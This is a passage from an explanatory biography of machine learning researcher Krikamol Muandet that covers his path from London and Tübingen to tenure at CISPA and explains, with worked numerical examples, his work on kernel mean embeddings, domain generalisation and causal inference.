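# Krikamol Muandet: career and research, from Tübingen to CISPA

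## Who is Krikamol Muandet, and where has he worked?

Krikamol Muandet is a Thai computer scientist who works on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. He is tenured faculty at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a national research centre in the German state of Saarland, where he leads the Rational Intelligence Lab. Much of his research starts from the practical difficulty that a model learns from data gathered in one place at one time, and then people use it somewhere else.

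Muandet trained in London and Tübingen, taught mathematics in Bangkok for two years, returned to Tübingen to run a research group, and moved to Saarland in 2022. CISPA announced his tenure on 7 September 2026 with an interview, Theobald's *Krikamol Muandet Successfully Completes His Tenure Review* (2026).

### Studies in London and Tübingen

Krikamol Muandet is from Songkhla, in southern Thailand, according to the title page of his doctoral thesis, *From Points to Probability Measures* (2015). He was publishing in machine learning by 2009. *Query Selection via Weighted Entropy in Graph-Based Semi-supervised Classification* (Muandet, Marukatat and Nattee, 2009) examines which unlabelled examples are most worth paying someone to label. In his thesis, Muandet thanks Sanparith Marukatat, the paper's second author, as a former supervisor.

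Muandet earned a master's degree in machine learning, with distinction, at University College London. According to his current CISPA profile, he worked mainly with Yee Whye Teh in the university's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which studies the theory of learning in brains and machines. A biography from his later Tübingen years, the Silbersalz Festival's *Krikamol Muandet*, also lists John Shawe-Taylor as a mentor. Shawe-Taylor co-wrote a standard textbook on kernel methods, which compare data points through a measure of similarity and became the subject of Muandet's doctorate.

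Muandet did his doctorate with Bernhard Schölkopf, who directs the Empirical Inference Department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He passed the oral examination on 30 September 2015, with Schölkopf and Andreas Schilling as examiners, and graduated summa cum laude from the University of Tübingen. His thesis develops learning algorithms that take whole probability distributions as inputs, rather than single data points. Most of it comes from six publications, and he contributed to six others during the same years.

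In the acknowledgments, Muandet names Schölkopf and Vladimir Vapnik as two of the very few people who drew him into machine learning. Vapnik is one of the founders of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from data can succeed, and Muandet helped organise a symposium for his 75th birthday. Muandet also gives particular thanks to three co-authors who specialise in kernel methods, Kenji Fukumizu, Bharath Sriperumbudur and Arthur Gretton. He says Fukumizu strongly influenced how he thinks about research, and he visited Fukumizu's group at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Japan.

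He also visited David Hogg at New York University's Center for Cosmology and Particle Physics, and Rebecca Oppenheimer let him join an observing run at Palomar Observatory in California. Astronomy fits his thesis rather well. The atmosphere disturbs every reading of a star, so astronomers measure repeatedly and end up with a spread of values for each object. A method that accepts distributions as data can use the whole spread, while a conventional one would keep only the average. Closer to his own field, he worked with Rob Fergus, whom he also thanks for his hospitality, and gave a talk to Ingo Steinwart's group in Stuttgart.

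### Bangkok, and a return to Tübingen

Muandet was a lecturer in the Department of Mathematics at Mahidol University in Thailand from January 2016 to December 2017. He then returned to the Max Planck Institute as a research group leader affiliated with Schölkopf's department from 2018 to 2022. His interests widened there to include cause and effect. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Krikamol Muandet* page, he aims to bring what a machine can learn from ordinary data closer to what a randomised experiment would reveal.

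During these years he also took on work for the field's main conferences. Machine learning researchers publish largely through conferences, so the people who run the reviewing influence what appears. The Silbersalz Festival biography lists him as an area chair, who oversees the reviewers for a batch of submissions, at ICML 2019 and at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2020. AISTATS's *Organizing Committee* list names him as publication chair for the 2021 edition of that conference, which covers artificial intelligence and statistics. Fukumizu was one of the two program chairs that year.

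In 2021 he also worked on explaining his research to the public through the AI Media Lab, a programme that paired scientists with artists. Cyber Valley, an AI research cluster in the Stuttgart and Tübingen region, supported the programme. Each scientist drew up a creative concept for their own research and was then matched with a collaborator. Muandet was paired with Rachel Briscoe, a British writer and producer, and the sound artist Jamie Perera, according to Cyber Valley's *Communicating AI to the general public*. In September the participants pitched their ideas at the Silbersalz science festival in Halle, whose theme that year was inequality. Muandet told Cyber Valley, for *AI in art and science communications*, that the work had forced him to think about aspects of his research he would otherwise have passed over. In July 2024, at ICML in Vienna, he recorded an episode of CISPA's podcast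 (2024).

### CISPA and the tenure review

CISPA began in Saarbrücken in 2011 with project money from the German federal government. According to the Helmholtz Association's *Helmholtz adds 19th member Center*, CISPA became a full member of the association, which runs Germany's large national research centres, on 1 January 2019. CISPA researches information security and trustworthy AI.

On 26 May 2022, CISPA, a security centre, announced that it had appointed Muandet, a learning theorist. He explained the move in *Dr. Krikamol Muandet to become new CISPA faculty member* (Theobald, 2022), saying that he had long wanted to train models on data from many sources, such as patients at different hospitals. This requires comparing the sources, which is only possible if information passes between them securely, and he hoped his new colleagues would help with that. He started on 1 September 2022 as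 tenure-track faculty, which in Germany means a fixed-term post with a path to a permanent one.

The path ends in a review. CISPA's recruitment page for a call that closed in November 2025 sets out four things that the centre assesses:

- the candidate's research;
- the ability to build and lead a group of strong researchers;
- success in winning third-party funding, meaning money from outside the centre;
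- contributions to the scientific community.

Each candidate has a mentor, and a promotion committee gives feedback at a mid-term evaluation. CISPA pays for three full-time research staff and asks for only one course per semester, so candidates have support and time for research. A successful candidate gets a permanent contract at a level that CISPA equates with an endowed full professorship. An unsuccessful one gets another year to ease the transition. These terms come from a later call than the one Muandet answered, but Theobald describes the programme in much the same way in the announcement of Muandet's tenure.

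By default, the tenure review takes place in the fifth year. Muandet's announcement came six days into his fifth year, so his review must have taken place mostly or entirely in his fourth. This is consistent with an older version of his CISPA profile, which describes him as "tenure-track faculty (fast track)". CISPA's current profile agrees with the announcement and lists him as tenured since 2026, but outdated copies of the older profile still circulate and give the impression that he has yet to pass the review.

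### The assumption his research questions

Understanding the research takes a few ideas from statistical learning theory. The first is the probability distribution, a rule for how likely each possible observation is. For a fair die, the rule is one sixth for each face. Nobody could write down the rule for photographs of skin taken in a clinic, but they still have a distribution, because some combinations of skin tone, lighting and type of mole turn up often and others hardly ever. If each photograph comes with a diagnosis, the distribution covers pairs and is usually written P(X, Y), where X is the photograph and Y is the diagnosis.

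Nobody gets to see P. What the designer of a diagnostic program has is a sample of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a set F of candidate models, each of which turns a photograph into a diagnosis. The standard recipe, which Muandet sets out in the opening chapter of his thesis and credits to Vapnik, is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model f in F with the smallest average error on the sample:

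R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Here ℓ is a loss function, which measures how bad each mistake is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, so R̂(f) is the share of training photographs that the model gets wrong. A model that gets 40 out of 1,000 wrong has an empirical risk of 0.04.

Patients do not care about the training photographs, of course. The quantity that matters to them is the true risk R(f), the average loss over everything that P can produce, including photographs that no one has taken yet. ERM uses R̂ as a stand-in for R, and a large part of learning theory asks when the stand-in is safe. The typical answer is a bound of this form:

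Probability that the largest gap |R̂(f) − R(f)| over all f in F exceeds ε ≤ g(ε, n, F)

where g shrinks to zero as n grows. The bound has to cover the largest gap over all the candidates, and not the gap for one model fixed in advance, because ERM goes looking for the model that did best on the sample. With enough candidates, some will have done well by luck.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the complexity of F must be limited. A set of models rich enough to memorise any list of diagnoses can always reach an empirical risk of zero, so reaching zero is no evidence of how well a model will diagnose the next patient. Second, the training data and the future data must be independent draws from the same distribution, P, which can be any distribution as long as it doesn't change.

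That second condition can easily fail in medicine. In the tenure interview with Theobald, Muandet describes a system that learns to detect skin cancer from one hospital's images, which its designers treat as if they represented every patient. When the system is used on people with other skin tones, or on pictures from another make of camera, it gives confident answers that lead to missed cancers or needless treatment. If P_A is the distribution at this hospital, A, and P_B is the distribution at another hospital, B, training on images from A brings R̂ close to the risk under P_A. Another million images from A would bring it closer still, but no closer to the risk under P_B. A routine test on new images from A would not reveal the problem, because the system would do well on them.

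This kind of difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on is called distribution shift. Each source of data with its own distribution, here each hospital, is called an environment, or a domain in much of the literature.

The natural remedy is to collect data from several hospitals and pool them. It helps less than one might expect, and a small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose hospital A contributes 9,000 images and hospital B contributes 1,000, and that there are two candidate models:

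| | Errors at A | Errors at B | Errors on the pooled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Model 2 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

ERM chooses model 1 because 6.6 is less than 8. If a third hospital with patients like B's then adopts the system, nearly one diagnosis in three will be wrong, although a model with an 8% error rate was available. The pooled average hid the problem because pooling discards the record of where each image came from.

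At a hospital that resembles A, however, model 2 makes twice as many mistakes as model 1. The better choice therefore depends on what the next hospital will be like, which the 10,000 images alone cannot show. They can still show how the known hospitals differ and what they have in common, provided there is a way to compare whole distributions using only a sample from each.

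## What did his doctoral work contribute to learning from distributions?

To compare hospitals, or any other environments, an algorithm needs a way to handle a whole distribution at once. Muandet's doctoral thesis, *From Points to Probability Measures*, was about how to do that. "Probability measure" is the mathematician's term for a probability distribution. When the inputs are distributions, a single data point is the special case of a distribution with all its weight in one place.

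Muandet gives several reasons for learning from distributions. One is that measurements can be noisy, as when astronomers take repeated readings of a star. In other problems, the group matters more than its members. For example, particle collisions can be unusual as a set even though each one looks normal. And a method that has to work in new hospitals must learn how distributions vary from one hospital to the next.

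### Turning a distribution into a point

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two data points are. Every kernel has a corresponding list of features φ(x), possibly infinite, and k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For single numbers, the kernel k(x, y) = (1 + xy)² has the features (1, √2·x, x²). The formula gives the inner product without anyone having to write out the features, and many learning algorithms use only these inner products.

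The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P is the average of these features over P:

μ_P = E[k(X, ·)], with X drawn from P

The dot marks an empty slot, so k(X, ·) stands for the features of X. Given a sample x₁ to xₙ, the usual estimate is the sample average:

μ̂_P = (1/n) · [k(x₁, ·) + … + k(xₙ, ·)]

Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. The method does not require P to have a particular shape, such as a bell curve.

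Once two distributions are points, one can measure how far apart they are. This distance, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and its square is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)]

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. In words, it compares the similarity within each distribution to the similarity across the two.

Suppose that P puts half its weight on −1 and half on 1, while Q puts all its weight on 0. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, the only feature is x itself. Its average is 0 under both distributions, so the embeddings coincide and the MMD is 0. With the kernel k(x, y) = (1 + xy)², two draws from P have the same sign half the time, which gives (1 + 1)² = 4, and opposite signs half the time, which gives 0, so the average is 2. Any pair that includes a draw from Q gives 1. The squared MMD is therefore 2 + 1 −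 2 × 1 = 1. The second kernel distinguishes P from Q because its features include x², which averages 1 under P and 0 under Q.

The choice of kernel determines which differences between distributions appear in their embeddings. A linear kernel keeps only the mean of a distribution, and a quadratic one keeps the mean and the spread. Some kernels, called characteristic, keep everything, so two distributions have the same embedding only if they are the same distribution. The widely used Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is characteristic.

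Muandet's doctoral work added better ways to estimate an embedding from a small sample, and algorithms that learn from a collection of embeddings. Embeddings existed before he began his doctorate, and researchers were already using the MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) credits the definition to Berlinet and Thomas-Agnan in 2004 and to Smola and colleagues in 2007.

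### Improving on the average

In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein showed that it is sometimes possible to improve on a plain average. Suppose x is a single noisy observation of d unknown means, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each entry. The obvious estimate of the means is x itself. James and Stein proposed multiplying x by 1 − (d − 2)σ²/‖x‖², which usually pulls the estimate towards zero. If d is at least 3, this lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true means are, even if the d quantities are unrelated.

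With Fukumizu, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and Schölkopf, Muandet carried this idea over to kernel means. Their shrinkage estimator mixes the usual estimate with a fixed point f*, chosen without looking at the data and usually set to zero:

μ̂_α = α·f* + (1 − α)·μ̂

If Δ is the expected squared error of the plain average and D is the squared distance between f* and the true kernel mean, the expected squared error of the mixture is α²D + (1 − α)²Δ. The first term is the error from pulling the estimate towards f* instead of the true mean, and the second is the remaining noise. Any α between 0 and 2Δ/(Δ + D) gives a smaller expected error than the plain average, and the best choice is Δ/(Δ + D). If Δ = 1 and D = 4, the best α is 0.2 and the error falls from 1 to 0.8.

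D depends on the true mean, which is unknown, so Muandet's practical version estimates α from the data. He proves that this adds an error of at most order n^(−3/2) compared with using the best α. This guarantee is weaker than James and Stein's. Shrinking reduces the error only by an amount of order n^(−2), which is smaller, so the proof does not rule out that the practical version does slightly worse than the average on a large sample.

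Shrinkage estimation did better in Muandet's simulations, especially with many dimensions and few data points. The gains on real data were modest. He tried the estimators in a simple classifier that assigns each case to the class with the nearer kernel mean. The best of three shrinkage estimators cut the error rate from 13.2% to 11.6% on a Parkinson's disease dataset, but none of them changed the error rate on a climate dataset.

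### Support measure machines

The support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier from the 1990s, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. It needs only the inner products between training examples, so it can work with any objects that have a kernel. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2012), in *Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines*, extended it to distributions. The simplest kernel between two distributions is the inner product of their embeddings:

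K(P, Q) = ⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ = E[k(X, Y)]

Averaging the similarities of every pair of points, one from each sample, estimates the similarity between the two distributions. Adding a second kernel, such as a Gaussian function of ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, allows curved boundaries between classes of distributions. The result is a support measure machine (SMM).

One could instead draw many points from each distribution and train an ordinary SVM on all of them. That would penalise the model's error on each point, whereas an SMM penalises the error of its average prediction over the distribution. Muandet shows in his thesis that the two penalties differ by at most 2·C_ℓ·C_f·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the distribution, and C_ℓ and C_f limit how fast the loss and the model's prediction can change. The difference is therefore small for narrow distributions and smooth models.

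Suppose each training example is a noisy measurement, represented by a Gaussian distribution centered on the measured value. If two examples have variances s₁² and s₂², and k is a Gaussian kernel of variance σ², then K is, apart from a scaling factor, a Gaussian kernel of variance σ² + s₁² + s₂². Noisier measurements therefore give a wider kernel, so their exact positions matter less. The 2012 paper introduces a "flexible" SVM based on this result, which gives each training point its own kernel.

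The experiments were small by later standards, and Muandet timed them on a desktop computer with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. In a synthetic test, the SMM classified ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions into two classes that differed in both mean and spread, after training on 500 distributions from each class. With Gaussian kernels at both levels, its accuracy was 89.7%. With a linear kernel at the first level, which keeps only the mean, accuracy was 87.8%, so information about spread added about two percentage points. A quadratic kernel at the first level also keeps the spread, but accuracy with it fell to 73.1%.

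The second test used handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, with 100 images of each digit. Muandet made 10, 20 or 30 altered copies of every image by scaling, shifting or rotating it, and treated the copies as a sample from one distribution. He compared three methods on four pairs of digits:

- an SVM trained on the original images;
- an SVM trained on all the copies, up to 6,000 of them;
- an SMM trained on one distribution per image.

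The SMM was the most accurate in most cases as the number of copies grew, and it needed much less computing than the SVM trained on all the copies.

For the third test, Muandet used images of bedrooms, living rooms, kitchens and offices, which earlier researchers had found hard to tell apart. He trained on 100 images of each and tested on the remaining 430. A common method at the time cut an image into patches, matched each patch to an entry in a visual vocabulary, and counted the matches for each entry. An SVM that compares these counts entry by entry treats nearly identical entries as unrelated. The SMM also uses the similarity between entries, and it performed better than both the SVM and an older topic model.

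With a Gaussian kernel, an embedding has infinitely many entries, so most algorithms have to work from a table of similarities between all pairs of training distributions. Muandet warns in his thesis that this can be impractical for large problems, and suggests replacing each embedding with a finite approximation.

### Finding anomalous groups

The SMM needs labels, but someone searching for unusual groups rarely has labelled examples of them. Muandet and Schölkopf's one-class version, published in 2013, learns a boundary around most of the groups' embeddings and flags any group that falls outside it. In one synthetic test, every group was a mixture of the same clusters, but a few groups mixed them in different proportions. The one-class SMM detected these groups, which a method that examines one point at a time would miss because each point belongs to a familiar cluster. Muandet also applied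 the one-class SMM to galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and to simulated searches for the Higgs boson.

He later reran the scene and particle physics tests with shrinkage estimators in place of the plain average. For the physics data, the score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen anomalous group above a randomly chosen normal one.

| Estimate of the kernel mean | Scenes, linear second kernel | Scenes, Gaussian second kernel | Physics, linear second kernel | Physics, Gaussian second kernel |
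|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 54.3% | 60.2% | 0.696 | 0.909 |
| Shrinkage by one overall factor | 55.2% | 63.0% | 0.697 | 0.911 |
| Shrinkage that varies by direction | 56.1% | 64.1% | 0.697 | 0.906 |

The second kernel made a far bigger difference than shrinkage did. Muandet writes that all the shrinkage estimators did better on both tasks, but the bottom right figure is an exception. He also tried several settings on the physics data and reported the best results. This tends to inflate the scores, because a researcher searching for unknown anomalies couldn't choose the settings that way.

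### Domain generalisation

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several environments so that it works in a new one from which its designers had no data. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, contrast this with transfer learning, where the designers have at least a little information about the new task. The thesis cites earlier work by Blanchard and colleagues (2011), which had already used a kernel between distributions to generalise to an unseen task.

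Their method, domain-invariant component analysis (DICA), looks for features that vary little between environments but still predict the label. It has four steps.

1. Embed the inputs from each of the N environments, which gives the points μ₁ to μ_N, and compute their average, μ̄.
2. Measure how scattered the environments are. The distributional variance is V = (1/N) · [‖μ₁ − μ̄‖² + … + ‖μ_N − μ̄‖²]. With a characteristic kernel, it is zero only if all the environments have the same distribution of inputs.
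3. Look for a few directions in feature space along which V is small. This alone is not enough, because a projection that sends every input to the same value has V = 0 and is useless. DICA therefore also requires that the projected features keep what the inputs reveal about the label.
4. Combine the two aims in a ratio. The numerator is the variation in the projected data that goes with the label. The denominator is V plus a term that limits complexity. Maximising the ratio is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve, and an ordinary classifier can then train on the projected data.

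The distributions P and Q from the earlier example can serve as two environments. With the quadratic kernel, each lies at a squared distance of 1/4 from their average, so V = 1/4. V comes entirely from the feature x², so dropping that feature makes V zero. This helps if the label depends on something else but hurts if the label depends on x².

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf also derived a bound on the error in new environments, which supports reducing the differences between the known ones. The bound assumes that the new and known environments come from the same source, like hospitals drawn at random from one pool. It does not cover kinds of hospital that are missing from the pool.

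They tested DICA on medical data in which each patient was an environment. One dataset held cell measurements from 30 patients with graft-versus-host disease, a complication of transplants, and DICA made a classifier more accurate on patients it had not been trained on. In another test, on random subsamples of the data, DICA beat the alternatives only when there were enough samples. It also had the smallest errors in predicting symptom severity in a Parkinson's disease dataset. The differences between these environments were real, but generalizing to a new patient in the same study is easier than generalizing to a new hospital or camera.

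DICA was an early example of a large family of methods that learn invariant features. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, a 2021 survey and study of the field, lists it among the earliest such work, ahead of neural networks with the same aim. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, a 2020 review of a decade of research, also places it in this family and notes that the approach has drawn criticism.

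One weakness is that matching distributions across domains can make a feature less predictive. Suppose 10% of the patients at one hospital have skin cancer and 30% at another. A feature that identified cancer perfectly would be positive for 10% of patients at the first hospital and 30% at the second, so a method that required identical distributions would have to distort it. DICA's numerator counteracts this, but matching distributions still conflicts with keeping features predictive.

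### The 2016 review and an alternative to the mean

The thesis contains a shortened version of a long review that Muandet was preparing with Fukumizu, Sriperumbudur and Schölkopf. They released the review in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017. They knew of no comparable review, and wrote theirs for readers who knew some machine learning but were new to kernel mean embeddings. It covers much more than Muandet's own algorithms, including reinforcement learning, the search for causes and tests of whether two variables are independent.

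A large part of the review deals with conditional distributions, such as the distribution of an outcome Y given a patient's characteristics X. Each value of X has its own distribution of Y, so the embedding is no longer a single point but a rule that assigns a point to every value of X. Such rules can be used to carry out the basic operations of probability, including Bayes' rule, without assuming a particular shape for any distribution. According to the review, these conditional embeddings are challenging to estimate in both theory and practice.

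The methods described so far summarise a distribution by an average. *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (Naslidnyk, Chau and colleagues, 2025), on which Muandet is the last of four authors, explores quantiles as an alternative. Quantiles are the values below which a given share of the data lies; the median is the 50% quantile. The method projects each data point onto a direction in feature space, which gives one number per point, and records the quantiles of those numbers. Repeating this for every direction gives the kernel quantile embedding. To compare two distributions, one averages the differences between their quantiles over many random directions.

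In the example of P and Q, the two kernel means were identical with k(x, y) = xy. But the 25% quantile is −1 under P and 0 under Q, so quantiles separate the distributions with the same kernel. Naslidnyk and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, quantiles can distinguish every pair of distributions that means can, and with some kernels they can distinguish more pairs.

They demonstrated this with a Gaussian and a more sharply peaked Laplace distribution that had the same mean and variance. They used a cubic kernel, which cannot separate the two by their mean embeddings. Tests based on the MMD failed even with 10,000 data points, while the quantile tests became more reliable as the sample grew.

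A Gaussian kernel would have removed that handicap, since it is characteristic and its means already contain all the information about a distribution. With such a kernel, quantiles can help only by making better use of a limited sample or limited computing time. The paper's image experiments, which used Gaussian kernels, are consistent with this. One experiment tested whether the methods could distinguish the images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, from those of CIFAR-10.1, a later set designed to match it. The slower methods, whose computing time grows with the square of the sample size, performed almost identically with or without quantiles. Among the fast methods, the quantile version was clearly better than an MMD approximation that took similar computing time.

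The choice of kernel for quantile tests is still an open problem, and so is the extension to conditional distributions.

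## What did he work on as a group leader in Tübingen?

After Muandet returned to Tübingen in 2018, much of his work was on causal inference, which uses data to try to work out what would happen if something were changed. For example, the distribution of blood pressure among a hospital's patients shows how it varies, but not what would happen if their doctors changed the treatment. In June 2022, shortly before he left for CISPA, he also released a paper of his own that applies a theorem about voting to learning from several environments.

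### Confounding

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 10 points. Without it, severe patients would have a reading of 170 and mild patients 130. There are 100 of each, and doctors give the drug mostly to the severe patients.

| | Severe patients | Mild patients | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80, with a reading of 160 | 20, with a reading of 120 | 152 |
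| Untreated | 20, with a reading of 170 | 80, with a reading of 130 | 138 |

The treated patients have higher blood pressure on average, so a simple comparison makes a useful drug look harmful. Severity is a confounder because it influences both whether patients get the drug and their blood pressure.

In a randomised drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups have a similar mix of patients. But experiments can be slow, expensive or unethical, and researchers often have only observational data, such as hospital records. Muandet wanted to narrow the gap between experiments and observational data, and his institute page lists a project called "Randomization via generalization".

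### Counterfactual mean embeddings

*Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2018) uses data from untreated patients to estimate how treated patients would have fared without a drug. No hospital record can contain this outcome, because each patient either took the drug or did not. Muandet wrote the paper with Motonobu Kanagawa, Sorawit Saengkyongam and his former supervisor, Sanparith Marukatat.

In the example, 80% of the treated patients have severe cases. Untreated patients have readings of 170 if severe and 130 if mild, so the treated group would have averaged 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × 130 = 162 without the drug. Their actual average is 152, which gives the correct effect of −10.

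The counterfactual mean embedding applies the same reasoning to the whole distribution of outcomes:

μ = E[μ(X)], with X drawn from the treated patients

Here μ(x) is the kernel mean embedding of the outcomes of untreated patients with characteristics x. The estimate is a weighted sum of the untreated patients' kernel features, with more weight on patients who resemble the treated ones. In the example, each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 0.8/20 = 0.04, and each mild one gets 0.2/80 = 0.0025. When patients differ in many ways and exact matches are rare, a second kernel measures how similar they are.

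This has a causal meaning only under two assumptions:

- The recorded characteristics include every confounder. If nobody wrote down how severe each case was, the method cannot correct for it.
- Every type of patient in one group also occurs in the other. If all severe patients took the drug, nobody could learn from the data how they would do without it.

The method needs more data than estimating an ordinary kernel mean does. Even under the paper's most favourable smoothness conditions, the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

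Muandet and colleagues wanted to compare whole distributions of outcomes because a treatment can change outcomes without changing their average. Suppose half of the patients have a blood pressure of 120 without a drug and half have 140. The drug lowers the first group to 110 and raises the second to 150. The average is 130 either way, so the average treatment effect is zero, even though the drug has made the patients with high blood pressure worse. The typical distance from the average rises from 10 to 20, and a comparison using a Gaussian kernel would detect the difference between the two distributions.

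They tested this on simulated data in which five characteristics influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the hardest case, the treatment added either 1 or −1 to each outcome with equal probability. They ran the same statistical test with a linear kernel, which compares only averages, and with a Gaussian kernel. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which each version reported a difference at the 1% significance level.

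| Simulated effect of the treatment | Linear, 50 data points | Gaussian, 50 data points | Linear, 100 data points | Gaussian, 100 data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adds 2 to every outcome | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adds 1 or −1 at random | 6.0% | 37.5% | 15.8% | 81.8% |

The Gaussian test performed just as well when the average changed and much better when it did not. However, the simulation had no hidden confounders, which is rarely certain with real records.

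Comparing distributions also cannot show what happened to each person. If a drug raised half the patients from 120 to 140 and lowered the other half from 140 to 120, the two distributions would be identical, even though every reading changed by 20 points.

The same method can estimate how a new recommendation system would perform using logs from the old one. The old system's users correspond to the untreated patients, and clicks are the outcome. *Bayesian Counterfactual Mean Embeddings and Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) added a measure of uncertainty to the method.

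Junhyung Park became a doctoral researcher in Tübingen in November 2019 and worked with Muandet. On his page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Park lists the theory of kernel embeddings, statistical learning theory and causality as his subjects.

### Instrumental variables

Another strand of the work dealt with confounders that nobody has recorded. Zhang, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Moment Restriction for Instrumental Variable Regression*, use the example of an airline that wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. A large conference can raise both, so the airline's records might suggest that higher prices attract customers. The sales Y depend on the price X as follows:

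Y = f(X) + ε

The function f is the effect of the price, and ε covers everything else, including conferences. Ordinary regression gets f wrong because ε and X are related.

An instrumental variable Z changes the price for reasons that have nothing to do with conferences. Zhang and colleagues use the cost of fuel, which has to meet three conditions:

- it influences ticket prices;
- it influences sales only through ticket prices;
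- it is unrelated to the other influences on sales.

It follows that E[Y − f(X) | Z] = 0, which is called a conditional moment restriction. This means that the part of sales the price does not explain must average zero at every level of fuel cost.

Suppose the average price is 100 and average sales are 80 when fuel is cheap, and that they are 120 and 70 when fuel is expensive. If f is a straight line, a + bX, the restriction gives two equations, 80 = a + 100b and 70 = a + 120b. Solving them gives b = −0.5, so raising the price by 2 reduces sales by one.

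Fuel costs take many values and f may be a curve, so in practice there are infinitely many equations. A common approach has two stages: first predict the price from the cost of fuel, then use the prediction to explain sales. Muandet, Mehrjou and colleagues (2019), in *Dual Instrumental Variable Regression*, worked on an equivalent form of this problem. Muandet, Jitkrittum and Kübler (2020), in *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction*, then found a way to combine all the equations into one number:

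R(f) = E[(Y − f(X)) · (Y′ − f(X′)) · k(Z, Z′)]

The formula compares pairs of independent observations. If f is too low whenever fuel is expensive, two observations with expensive fuel will both have positive errors. The product of these errors is positive, and the kernel gives it a large weight because the fuel costs are similar. With a suitable kernel, R(f) is zero exactly when the restriction holds. Zhang and colleagues find f in one step by minimising R(f) on the data. This is a version of ERM that uses pairs of observations.

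Heiner Kremer, who did his doctorate with Schölkopf, worked on empirical likelihood, another way to train models under such restrictions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Kernel Methods and Probabilistic Modeling*, this approach learns a model together with an estimate of the data distribution. The estimate stays as close to the data as the restrictions allow. In his June 2022 paper, Muandet thanks Kremer for discussions.

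### Proxies for an unseen confounder

Good instruments are hard to find. *Proximal Causal Learning with Kernels* (2021) instead uses proxies, imperfect measurements of the hidden confounder. Afsaneh Mastouri and Yuchen Zhu of University College London were joint first authors, and Gretton and Muandet were joint last authors.

Their example is how making children repeat a school year affects their maths scores. A child's willingness to learn influences both the decision and the scores, but schools don't record it. Two tests serve as proxies for it, one taken before the decision and one after.

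Suppose that half of all pupils are willing to learn. If they all repeated a year, the willing ones would score 80 in maths and the others 50, for an average of 65. Willing pupils pass the early test 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time. A researcher who cannot see willingness could still observe the following about pupils who did repeat a year:

| Result on the later test | Share who passed the early test | Average maths score |
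|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 72.5 |
| Low | 35% | 57.5 |

The method looks for a value h for each early test result that explains both averages:

0.65 · h(pass) + 0.35 · h(fail) = 72.5

0.35 · h(pass) + 0.65 · h(fail) = 57.5

The solution is h(pass) = 90 and h(fail) = 40. Half of all pupils pass the early test, so the estimated average is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65, which is the true average. The gap between 90 and 40 is wider than the true gap between 80 and 50 to make up for the errors in the early test. The same calculation for pupils who did not repeat a year gives the average to compare with this one.

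This only works if the later test doesn't help predict maths scores once we know a pupil's willingness and whether they repeated the year. The early test must depend only on willingness, apart from chance. The proxies must also carry enough information about the confounder. If all of these variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the confounder. Since nobody observes the confounder, we cannot fully confirm these conditions from the data.

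Mastouri and colleagues developed a two-stage method and a one-step method based on the maximum moment restriction. They fitted models to real datasets and simulated new data from those models so they could check the methods against known answers. The table shows the average error in the estimated effect.

| Method | Repeating a year, maths | Repeating a year, reading | Abortion and crime |
|---|---|---|---|
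| Two-stage | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.129 |
| One-step | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary adjustment for one set of proxies | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| No adjustment | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.330 |

Both methods did far better than ignoring the confounder. But a simpler method, which treats one set of proxies as if they were the confounder, did about as well on the school data and much better on the crime data. The new methods did better in a separate simulation, which the team designed so that the simpler method would fail. With 1,000 data points, their errors were 0.49 and 0.47, against 0.72 for the simpler method. The new methods are therefore most useful when the proxies are poor, which can be hard to know in advance.

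### Applying Arrow's theorem to learning

In *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022), Muandet applies to machine learning a foundational result from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no way of combining voters' rankings into one overall ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In Muandet's version, the voters are environments and the candidates are models.

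Suppose that three models have these errors in three environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
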